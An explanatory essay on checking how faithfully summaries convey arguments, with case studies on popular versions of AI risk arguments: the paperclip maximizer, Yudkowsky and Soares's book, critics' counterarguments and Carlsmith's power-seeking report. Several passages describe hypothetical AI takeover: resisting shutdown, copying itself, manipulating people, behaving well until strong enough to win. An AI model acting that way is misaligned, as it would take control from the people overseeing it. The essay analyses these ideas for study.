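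Warning readers that a topic is controversial or complex weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) tested a short video warning about the bias, in an experiment where 179 people watched animated summaries of studies. The video made no difference, and simplified animations still made the studies seem more credible and viewers more confident that they could evaluate them. The viewers also rated how comprehensible the studies were, which again measures the feeling of understanding.

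Extra confidence can be justified, since someone who can follow an argument can judge it better. A reader test should therefore record confidence alongside each answer. A summary has done harm if its readers are more confident than readers of the original but give worse answers.

### Questions that test the argument

One simple test is to have people read the summary, put it away, and write down the conclusion and the reasons for it. The checker then compares their answers with the source's premises. This shows whether readers connect the reasons to the conclusion without prompting, but the results also depend on their memory and how much they care to write. In the study by Guo and colleagues, multiple-choice questions showed a significant difference between human and AI summaries but free recall did not, so recall alone may miss real differences.

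A more precise test is to ask whether the argument would still support its conclusion if a given premise were false. For the water notice, with the record of ten years without illness added as a convergent premise, the questions could look like this:

| Suppose that… | Do the committee's reasons still support "the water is safe"? |
|---|---|
| nobody had changed the filter for three months | Not through the rule, only through the health record |
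| the last inspection had found algae | Not through the rule, only through the health record |
| several villagers had fallen ill from the water years ago | Yes, through the rule |
| the filter were a different make | Yes, as before |

The last row identifies readers who assume that every change breaks the argument. Asking "Would the water still be safe?" would test something different, because water can be safe even when the reasons given for its safety fail.

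A checker can also ask readers for the strongest objection and whether the committee answered it. Readers may think of an objection that the summary omits, or a better one than the villager's, so the checker needs two comparison groups, one that reads the original and one that reads neither text. If people who read nothing mention returning algae as often as those who read the notice, the checker learns little about the summary from this question. If readers of the original also forget about lead, the summary may not be the cause.

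Nobody seems to have published a trial of these last two questions on readers of summaries. The reason for asking them is conceptual, since someone who doesn't know which premises the conclusion depends on hasn't fully understood the argument.

### The ideological Turing test

A more demanding test is whether people who hold a position accept someone else's statement of it as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this in 2011, according to the EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*. He named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human.

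Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tested how well people could imitate their opponents' reasons on three British controversies. Six hundred people each gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the imitated position agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason from their own side. About 54% of imitations passed on Covid-19 vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

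Ratings of imitated reasons need to be compared with ratings of real ones. When only "agree" or "strongly agree" counted as a pass, vegans passed 32% of the time and non-vegans 71%. But non-vegans gave even other non-vegans' reasons an average of only 4.49 out of 7. When the pass mark was based on how each side rated its own members' reasons, both groups passed 71% of the time. The mark was low for the vegans, though. The researchers rounded 4.49 down to 4, the midpoint of the scale, so a vegan's imitation could pass with a rater who neither agreed nor disagreed.

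An American version gave a similar result. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 people wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, with half of them pretending. Another 746 people couldn't tell the real statements from the fakes. A statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed.

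Some attempts have been less successful. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes a 1972 study of students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War. Students on both sides rejected statements of their own view more often when an opponent had written them.

These tests measure whether someone knows what the other side tends to say, not whether they know how its reasons fit together. Brand and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for good, logical or coherent reasons, so a person could pass by listing three familiar points in any order.

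The checker could ask someone who has read only the summary to write out the whole argument. People who hold the position would then judge whether this version gives their reasons and connects them correctly. If they could also question the writer, the writer would find it harder to pass by repeating slogans. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes debates in which people defended an assigned position, but the aim was to reduce hostility between opponents.

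### The author's approval

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a passage that Brand and colleagues quote, similarly advises critics to restate a position so clearly and fairly that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Only the original author can settle some questions, such as whether the committee meant its rule strictly or as a rule of thumb.

But authors may also welcome a summary that improves their argument. The committee might be pleased to read that "the intake is free of algae", although its notice reports only the last inspection. The committee also has little incentive to complain when a summary drops the villager's objection, so the villager is a better person to check that part.

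Authors may also overlook a missing premise because they already know it. A committee member who reads "The intake was clear, so the water is safe" may think of the filter automatically and find nothing wrong.

The evidence for this is indirect. Peters and colleagues suggest that scientists may use generics partly because they expect readers to add the same limits they would add themselves. Their study didn't test this, and one result counts against a simple version of the idea. Psychologists distinguished between generic and hedged findings more sharply than laypeople did, but they should have rated the two much the same if they treated generics as already hedged. However, the psychologists were judging isolated findings, and authors may be less alert when they read about their own work.

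A checker can reduce the problem by giving the author a list of the original premises and caveats and asking them to underline the words in the summary that express each one, instead of asking whether the summary is right. A committee member who reaches "The filter is changed monthly" will find nothing to underline. Someone who has read only the summary can also write out the argument for the author to correct. That version shows what a reader without the author's knowledge took from the summary.

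## What has happened to arguments about AI risk in popular versions?

Most people know the arguments about AI risk from headlines, talks, films and thought experiments. Some people who made the original arguments have complained about these versions, and reviewers have accused some authors of misrepresenting their own case. These complaints can be mistaken, because authors can misremember what they wrote and reviewers can misread it, so a checker has to compare each complaint with the original wording where it survives.

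### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known thought experiment about AI risk is about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth into paperclip factories. In the popular version, someone asked the AI to make paperclips. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun asks readers to imagine "giving a sufficiently capable AI one objective", which is to make as many as possible.

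Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says retelling has distorted his paperclip example into a story about an AI in charge of a paperclip factory. In a podcast conversation, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), he recalled answering somebody who thought that whatever a smarter being created would be worthwhile. He worried that an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning preferences that nobody chose, and that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips would happen to satisfy them best. He thinks no AI lab would be foolish enough to ask for paperclips, and that the hard part is getting an AI to adopt and keep any particular goal.

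*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* explains the technical terms for these two failures: outer misalignment, where people ask for the wrong thing, and inner misalignment, where the AI ends up with a different goal from the one they gave it. The remedies differ, because choosing goals more carefully would help with outer misalignment, but even a perfectly chosen goal is useless if the AI doesn't adopt it. A summary that swaps one failure for the other keeps the conclusion but changes the reason for it, like the summary that said the water is safe because the committee inspects it.

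Another original version, besides Yudkowsky's, is in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses paperclips as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal, to show that an AI need not have humanlike motives. Later he suggests that a "well-meaning team of programmers" could produce such an AI through "a big mistake in designing its goal system". That mistake could be either kind of failure. In the same paragraph he warns people to "be careful about what we wish for", which is close to the popular lesson, although no one in the paper asks an AI for paperclips.

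The dates don't show who had the paperclip idea first. *What’s wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a forum discussion, traces it to a message that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. In it he mentioned a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", but didn't say how it came to have that goal. Bostrom's paper came out the same year, and people usually write papers months before they appear. Yudkowsky believes the idea was his, but told Harris that it "could still be Bostrom."

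| Version | Why the AI makes paperclips |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's message, March 2003 | Not explained |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Programmers made a mistake in designing its goals |
| Yudkowsky, speaking to Harris in 2018 | Its makers wanted something else, but it ended up with a random goal |
| Arun | Somebody gave it that objective |

So anyone who presents Arun's version as Yudkowsky's argument is distorting it. The popular version in general isn't necessarily a distortion, because it can also be a loose retelling of Bostrom. Readers wouldn't have learned the difference from Yudkowsky's own reference entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, which defines the AI by its preference for paperclips and doesn't mention that nobody intended the goal.

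Editors of the community encyclopedia on the forum LessWrong faced the same problem of evidence. The edit history of the entry *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that they first called inner misalignment the "originally intended lesson", then wrote that "Yudkowsky has since stated" that it was. The later wording is better because it claims only what the record supports. They also credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. The entry is now called *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, which makes it harder to imagine that someone asked the AI to make the objects.

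Bostrom has also used the example to illustrate how an AI could divert most resources to infrastructure in pursuit of almost any goal, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of his 2014 book. Even an AI that wanted only ten paperclips might keep working to become more certain that there were ten. This lesson doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so the popular version preserves it.

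Popular versions also leave out the conclusion of Bostrom's 2003 paper. He thought a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, and concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built one "with great care, as soon as possible". A summary of the paper needs to include this conclusion, even if a retelling of the thought experiment doesn't. A reader who knows only the paperclip example could easily think that Bostrom was arguing against building superintelligence.

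### A book title without its condition

Other people simplified the paperclip story, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, simplified their own argument in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their full thesis, which is that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and an understanding of AI remotely like the present one.

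The title drops that condition, so it also covers a superintelligence that people might build in fifty years with much better methods. Adding "now," as in "If Anyone Builds It Now, Everyone Dies," would restore most of the limit.

Few readers expect a title to include every condition. But a former colleague of the authors, who recommends the book to lay readers while rejecting its thesis, complains that the text also switches between the limited and the unlimited claim. The colleague describes two ways to get from one to the other. One is to assume that the world won't change much:

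1. If anyone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. People will build it in a world very like today's, either because they will build it soon or because weaker AI will have changed little by then.
3. So if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

The other allows for change:

1. If anyone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
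2. The world may be very different by then. Powerful AI may have existed for years, and researchers may have much more experience in controlling it.
3. Those differences won't change the outcome.
4. So if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

The colleague words the conclusion as "everyone will die", which also requires that somebody builds superintelligence. In each version, the limited claim supports the title only if the extra premise is also true. The colleague thinks the authors rely on the version that allows for change, since they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive. The colleague thinks that version's extra premise is false, because the years before superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the risk, and complains that the book hardly discusses the premise.

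Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, identifies a related gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier argues that the claim assumes a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from AI below human level to AI far above it, and that researchers can learn from their mistakes if AI improves gradually. Collier found only two sentences about fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no defence of it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, but Collier wasn't persuaded.

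Each of them has a point. The argument depends on the premise that methods tested on weaker AI will fail on the first AI able to kill everyone. A fast takeoff would be one reason to believe this. But even if AI improved slowly, a system might behave well until it became strong enough to win a conflict, and nobody could safely test what it would do after that. The principle of charity therefore favours this weaker premise over one that assumes a fast takeoff, though Collier is right that it still needs a defence.

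According to Kraus, the authors argue in their online supplement that an AI that people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on earlier methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Kraus objects that they don't explain why the break between the two regimes should be so sharp.

Lack of space doesn't explain why popular retellings of the title omit the premise, since Yudkowsky fit it into a single clause of a short talk for a general audience. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he told listeners to expect failure on the first critical try because a truly dangerous AI would be "meaningfully different from AI systems stupider than that". In Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, Harlan Stewart, also on MIRI's staff, answers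 a question about the probability of doom by distinguishing the overall chance of disaster from the risk if somebody built a superintelligence tomorrow with current methods.

The title may well be a fair statement of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The charge of distortion holds only if a reader takes the title as a summary of the thesis the book sets out to prove.

Restoring the condition wouldn't prove the thesis, because two of the three questions Kraus considers unsettled are about the limited claim itself. They are how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right goals and whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The third is what will happen before superintelligence arrives. The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing. Kraus finds this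 implausible, because earlier disruptions, such as job losses and deepfake scams, could alarm the public and push governments to act. The authors accept in their supplement that alarm may grow, but doubt that people would respond well.

Collier's other complaint is that the book gives different reasons from the ones that first convinced its authors. The book stresses that AIs are "grown, not crafted", meaning that training produces them and nobody writes their goals line by line. But Yudkowsky also expected disaster in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change as it rapidly improved itself, and Collier notes that Soares still accepted this argument in 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares may have two independent arguments. One way to check is to ask whether they would still expect disaster if engineers could write an AI's goals directly.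 If so, a reader who knows only the newer argument has missed part of their case.

### Popular arguments against existential risk

Critics who think existential risk gets too much attention have mostly made their case in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated three of these arguments as numbered premises. The popular version came first, so any distortion would be in the formal version. Swoboda and colleagues say they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" than with the reasoning, and that a given critic might not accept every part of a reconstruction.

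| Argument | Premises, shortened | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians toward future AI. If it has these effects, it distracts from current harms. | Such talk distracts from the harms AI causes today. |
| Human frailty | AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness or poor foresight. Reducing those failings would reduce the risk, and there are other good reasons to do so. If so, takeover scenarios need little extra work. | There is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover. |
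| Checkpoints | A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints, such as the decision to build it or to give it access to weapons. People can intervene at each one. | People can prevent the threat by making the right decisions. |

Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does, and they note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long dominated policy debates. As for politicians, California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. They also cite Erich Grunewald's analysis, which found that interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown.

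That evidence is weaker than it looks, because attention to current harms could have grown but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction may occur, since some measures against current harms may do little about existential risk. Their objection is strongest against the claim that the distraction is large.

Critics of the human frailty argument agree that reducing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks, but they see a dilemma in its first premise. Researchers working separately might together create a danger even though none of them had acted recklessly. A defender can reply that their failure to coordinate was itself a human failing. But if every possible cause counts as a failing, the premise becomes trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. Working out which failings matter most may also require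 studying the takeover scenarios that the argument would set aside.

One discussion of the checkpoints argument distinguishes between what people can do before and after a superintelligence exists. Afterwards, it might hack into weapons systems, manipulate people or copy itself to avoid a shutdown. Stopping it beforehand is more promising, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. Recognizing one is hard because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. Agreement is also hard, and no leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

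This is a reasonable answer to the argument in the table, but the claim in one of its main sources is narrower. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the checkpoints as "red flags" that would show when the risk was becoming more urgent. They conclude that extinction by a superintelligent AI shouldn't yet be a global priority on a par with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not that people could always prevent it. They call such an extinction "not an impossibility" and want some research on it to continue.

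The reconstruction also leaves out Richards and colleagues' reply to the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend preparing for this as people already do for phishing, with training and software. Those measures might not be enough against a superintelligence, but a reader of the reconstruction wouldn't know that they had considered the objection.

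The reconstruction would have two errors if it were a summary of Richards and colleagues, because it changes the conclusion and drops a reply. But it isn't presented as one, and it also draws on simpler statements by other people. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't just turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 Schmidt had called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. Quoting only the earlier remark gives an outdated account of his view.

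Like Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the article by Richards and colleagues has a title that is stronger than its text. The word "illusion" in the title implies that the risk doesn't exist, whereas the text describes it as extremely unlikely and speculative. Editors often choose the titles of magazine articles, so Richards and colleagues may not be responsible for this one, but it still makes their claim sound more certain.

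Richards and colleagues also simplify the argument they oppose. They write that discussions of existential risk often assume that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones, and they reply with examples from evolution. Some advocates do compare people with chimpanzees to make the danger vivid. But Yudkowsky's argument rests on what an AI with the wrong goals would have reason to do, and doesn't need a law about species. Richards and colleagues come closer to that argument when they discuss competition for resources. They reply that AI depends on people for energy, chips and maintenance, and would have reason to preserve them until machines can do all that work.

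### One misread word in a news article

An error can be harder to see when the popular version keeps the original's vocabulary. The pseudonymous writer skluug describes a case from the news site Vox. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written about a possible future in which AI systems seek "influence". Vox writer Dylan Matthews explained this as influence over people, such as a start-up founder's influence over investors.

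Christiano meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. When a reader pointed out the difference, he agreed that Vox had made a mistake, but added that his own word probably gave people the wrong idea. This error narrows the scope of a claim, whereas most errors in science news widen it. A faithfulness check could easily miss it, because the source's word "influence" usually means what Matthews took it to mean.

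The mistake also fit the article's headline that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the film *The Terminator*. Christiano commented that this part of his account was more like *The Terminator*. He couldn't tell whether the misreading had led to the article's theme or the other way round.

skluug thinks that people who reject the comparison with *The Terminator* often misdescribe the film too. The journalist Kelsey Piper summed up such stories as ones in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In the film, however, the AI system Skynet attacks because it "saw all people as a threat", and in the sequel it fights back when they try to switch it off. That is much closer to what researchers worry about than hatred would be. The comparison is misleading in other ways, since the films involve time travel and give people a fair chance of winning.

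### Is a two-step argument enough?

skluug goes on to defend a very short version of the case for concern:

1. People may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves.
2. That AI may not share their goals.

Joseph Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument for AI risk has six premises. skluug, who claims no expertise, thinks two are enough for a summary "of the case for taking AI risk seriously", partly because researchers disagree about the details. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, expect different kinds of disaster. A longer summary has to choose between such views, and a reader who finds a flaw in the chosen one may wrongly dismiss the others too. If the summary includes fast takeoff, for instance, evidence of gradual progress will seem to refute the whole concern.

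Most readers of the short version will supply the missing premise that a powerful AI with different goals could do great harm. With that premise, the two statements about what "may" happen can support the conclusion that the risk deserves attention, but not that disaster is likely, let alone that everyone dies.

Some readers will also have trouble accepting one of the steps. Harris and Yudkowsky discuss two doubts from guests on Harris's podcast. One guest, the physicist David Deutsch, expects future AIs to be like our descendants and inherit our values. Yudkowsky answers with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. He imagines somebody offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would become very good at making paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research. An AI that wanted paperclips for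 their own sake could plan just as well.

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had a different doubt. If an AI made too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it. The reply relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals share some reasons for action, such as a reason to stay switched on. Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." The two-step argument contains neither reply, so it may satisfy only readers who never had these doubts.

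Including all the premises doesn't guarantee that readers will take them in, however. Yudkowsky once listed his premises for Bryan Caplan, the economist who proposed the ideological Turing test, and asked which ones he denied. The first item alone made four claims:

- Intelligence can serve any compact goal.
- An AI can reason about the means to any end it is given.
- AIs are not automatically nice.
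- Moral internalism, roughly the view that whoever recognizes what is right must be motivated to do it, is false.

Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other claims too full of jargon to judge and wrongly assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. Even if moral internalism were true, for example, an AI might still do harm because it was mistaken about what is right. The list included all four claims, but Caplan, an educated reader who was trying to answer it, took in only one.

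A reader test could show which version works better. Researchers would randomly give lay readers the two-step argument, a longer one or neither, then ask why an AI with different goals might harm people, whether the argument would still work if people could always switch the AI off, and how likely a disaster is. The results would support skluug's view if readers of the short version explained the danger about as well as readers of the long one and were no more certain of disaster. They would count against that view if those readers mostly talked about hatred or remembered "may" as "will".

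The test could also show whether longer versions mislead readers, for example if readers merged separate premises, as Caplan did, or mistook one researcher's forecast for the view of the whole field. Counting how many readers each version persuades wouldn't show whether it misleads them, because a story about robots that hate people might persuade more readers than either version.

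## How would one check a summary of a safety argument from start to finish?

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a suitable example because he numbers his premises and gives each one a probability, so a checker can test a summary's arithmetic as well as its wording. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that people will lose control of AI systems whose goals nobody intended. Instrumental convergence would give such systems a reason to seek power.

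The whole check has eight steps:

1. Fix the version and date of the original.
2. List its premises, the links between them and its caveats.
3. Mark what the summary's purpose allows it to drop.
4. Label every other item as kept, missing or changed.
5. Check that the conclusion still follows.
6. Compare the certainty and scope of the two texts.
7. Have a second person repeat the labelling.
8. Test the check itself with planted errors.

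### Which version?

Carlsmith posted the first public draft on 28 April 2021, as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The later version of the report contains both figures, but has a new number only for the total, not for the six premises.

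A summary written today that gives only 5% is therefore out of date, though a 2021 summary was right to report that figure. A summary that lists the six original probabilities and then gives "more than 10%" as their result mixes two versions. Carlsmith worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, but the draft presents his personal views, so "Open Philanthropy estimates 5%" would also be wrong.

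### Premises, links and caveats

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.

This table shortens his premises and gives his original credences, meaning how probable he thought each one was. The last two columns are simple calculations from those credences.

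| By 2070… | Credence | Product so far | Final product without this premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
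| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in high-impact ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Each credence assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5 is not Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI will disempower humanity. It is the chance that power-seeking will go that far if it has already done enormous damage. To get the chance that all six premises are true, he multiplies:

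0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The premises are linked differently from those in the water notice. If each premise is treated as simply true or false, premises 5 and 6 already imply a catastrophe, because AI can't disempower humanity unless somebody has built it. The earlier premises help show how likely premise 5 is. So a theorem prover could accept a summary that left out premise 3, and the omission would affect only the probabilities.

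Carlsmith's main caveats also belong on the list:

- The estimate covers only misaligned, power-seeking AI. It excludes, for example, AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.
- It is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.
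- The numbers are rough and unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

He also gives reasons to doubt individual premises. Specialized systems might do most of the work that seems to need APS systems, ordinary testing might reveal many problems before deployment, and early accidents might lead governments and companies to act.

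It helps to put the list in a table with room for the other text's wording. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses such a table to match Carlsmith's premises to its own claims, with a warning that the two sets are not identical. One of its claims is about "situational awareness", an AI's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. This differs from the similar-sounding "strategic awareness" because an AI could have it without understanding what power over people would achieve.

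### What the summary may drop

A checker should decide what a summary must include before reading it closely, because it is easy to excuse an omission afterwards. That depends on what the summary is for. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* introduces a whole family of arguments in one sentence, citing Carlsmith among several others. The sentence describes the worry that AI agents may seek power and disempower humanity "in a permanent and catastrophic fashion". It gives no premises, probabilities or date, and doesn't need them to introduce the arguments.

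A briefing for a legislator on Carlsmith's estimate needs much more detail, including the date, the revision and the premises, since the legislator may want to know which premises a new law could affect. It can leave out the $1 trillion threshold, which Carlsmith offers only as an example of "high-impact".

A summary can drop the caveats about a number if it also drops the number. If it keeps "5%", it also has to keep "by 2070" and "from power-seeking AI", because the figure means something else without them.

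### The completed table

The table below covers Carlsmith's abstract and Rohin Shah's summary for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), a weekly publication about AI alignment research. Shah begins with a one-paragraph "quick version of the argument", then defines the terms, discusses possible remedies and reports the estimate. The quick version has its own column because some readers will stop there.

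"Kept" means the checker can quote words from the summary that mean the same as the original item. "Changed" means the item appears in the summary with a different meaning. For example, Imperial College London's poster *Is AI an Existential Risk?* gives a version of premise 4 in which deployed systems will "fail in unintended and high-impact ways". A system can fail without seeking power, so this premise counts as changed.

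| Item | Abstract | Quick version | Whole newsletter entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | Changed: no strategic awareness | Changed: "will likely build" | Changed: "will likely build" |
| 2. Strong incentives | Kept | Missing | Changed: incentives for generality and risky deployment |
| 3. Harder to build safely | Kept | Changed: no comparison with attractive unsafe systems | Changed: same |
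| 4. High-impact power-seeking | Kept | Changed: no large-scale damage | Changed: merged with 5 and 6 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | Changed: not "permanent" | Changed: not "permanent" | Changed: not "permanent" |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Six separate credences | May drop | May drop | May drop |
| About 5% by 2070 | Kept, with the revision | Changed: "will probably fail" | Kept |
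| Rough, unstable numbers | Kept | May drop | Missing |
| Lower bound | Missing | May drop | Kept |
| Only power-seeking AI | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Reasons to doubt the premises | May drop | May drop | Missing |

The abstract summarizes the argument well, but the two changes it makes affect the reasoning. First, it describes the systems as "relevantly powerful and agentic" without naming strategic awareness. A reader could take "relevantly" to cover that property, but Carlsmith has elsewhere called it "pretty crucial" to the reason for expecting AI to seek power. Second, the abstract uses "full disempowerment" instead of permanent disempowerment. If people could regain control after a year, premise 6 would be much harder to accept, because an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future.

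Shah's entry reports the result accurately and keeps the lower-bound caveat, which even the abstract lacks. It mentions that there are six claims but doesn't say what they are. Most of the entry covers seven possible remedies and why each seems hard. Because it explains that side at such length, it should also include some of the reasons the estimate is only 5%. Otherwise, readers may wonder why the estimate is so low when all seven remedies seem hard.

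### Does the conclusion still follow?

Because premises 5 and 6 alone imply the conclusion, the checker also has to test whether a summary's premises lead to its number. A summary that leaves out premise 3 but keeps the other five credences implies a risk of 12.8%, because omitting a premise has the same effect as treating it as certain. If the summary still gives 5%, a reader can multiply the credences and see that something is missing. If the summarizer has recalculated the total, the numbers will be consistent even though the result is wrong.

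A summary can merge premises safely if it also adjusts the numbers. In an appendix, Carlsmith cuts his argument to three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. The second is his old premise 3. He lowers his credence in it from 40% to 35% because it no longer assumes strong incentives, without which people would be less tempted to deploy a risky system.

A bare "10%" is harder to check, because it could mean several things:

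- Someone who takes premises 1 and 2 for granted gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 9.9%.
- Carlsmith's revised estimate of May 2022 is more than 10%, and it takes nothing for granted.
- In 2021, 10% was the top of the range in which his central estimate moved.

The first figure is the original 5.1% expressed as a conditional probability, while the second is a revised estimate. A summarizer can prevent the confusion by labeling them, for example as "10% if such systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them" and "more than 10%, as of 2022".

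### Certainty and scope

Shah writes in the quick version that people will try to avert the catastrophe "but will probably fail". Carlsmith's estimates don't support "probably" at any stage before the disempowerment. On his numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 9.9% given the first two premises, 24.7% given the first three, and 38% given the first four, when power-seeking AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage.

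Shah's paragraph can be read charitably as a fair account of the classic argument, though not of Carlsmith's verdict on it. Shah introduces it as the argument that Carlsmith investigates, and someone who made that argument might well say "probably". Carlsmith's own premises also use "will" throughout, and only his credences show how far he believes them. But a reader who stops after this paragraph could easily miss the distinction. A sentence such as "Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely but disturbingly possible" would have prevented the mistake.

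To check scope, the checker looks for small substitutions in wording. "A 5% chance that AI will kill everyone" would be wrong, because people could survive and still lose all power permanently. "A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe" is too broad, because Carlsmith included only routes that involve power-seeking.

### A second person

Someone else should now label the same summary from the same list, without seeing the first labels. They might reasonably count the abstract's version of premise 1 as kept, or decide that "existential catastrophe" already implies permanence.

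The two should then discuss their differences and revise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used this method to collect experts' preferences between AI safety research proposals. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards for preferences held with strong confidence, though part of that rise comes from setting aside the less confident judgments. The recorded discussions showed that some disagreements were real, while others arose because one person had misread the text. A second labeller can fix a misreading quickly. If a real disagreement remains, the table should show both labels, since forcing a single answer would hide the ambiguity.

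### A structure that critics reject

The list in step 2 uses Carlsmith's six premises, but some of his critics think that dividing the argument this way lowers the estimate. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls this the multi-stage fallacy. People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, the result tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three steps and 1 in 64 for six. Soares made his own estimates with both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

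Soares suggests giving more weight to disjunctions, where any one of several routes leads to disaster, and breaking down survival in the same way as catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take the problem seriously. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60% in these conditions would give it only a 22.5% chance. Soares used these numbers, which he didn't endorse, to show that the side that needs several things to go right tends to look unlikely.

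Carlsmith replied that the example tacitly assumes that survival requires all three, and that nobody should be certain of that. He also thinks some claims really are conjunctive. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it's right to multiply the probabilities. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that refusing to split a claim can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. He granted that catastrophe could come by routes outside his six premises, but doubted that those routes made up more than half of the risk.

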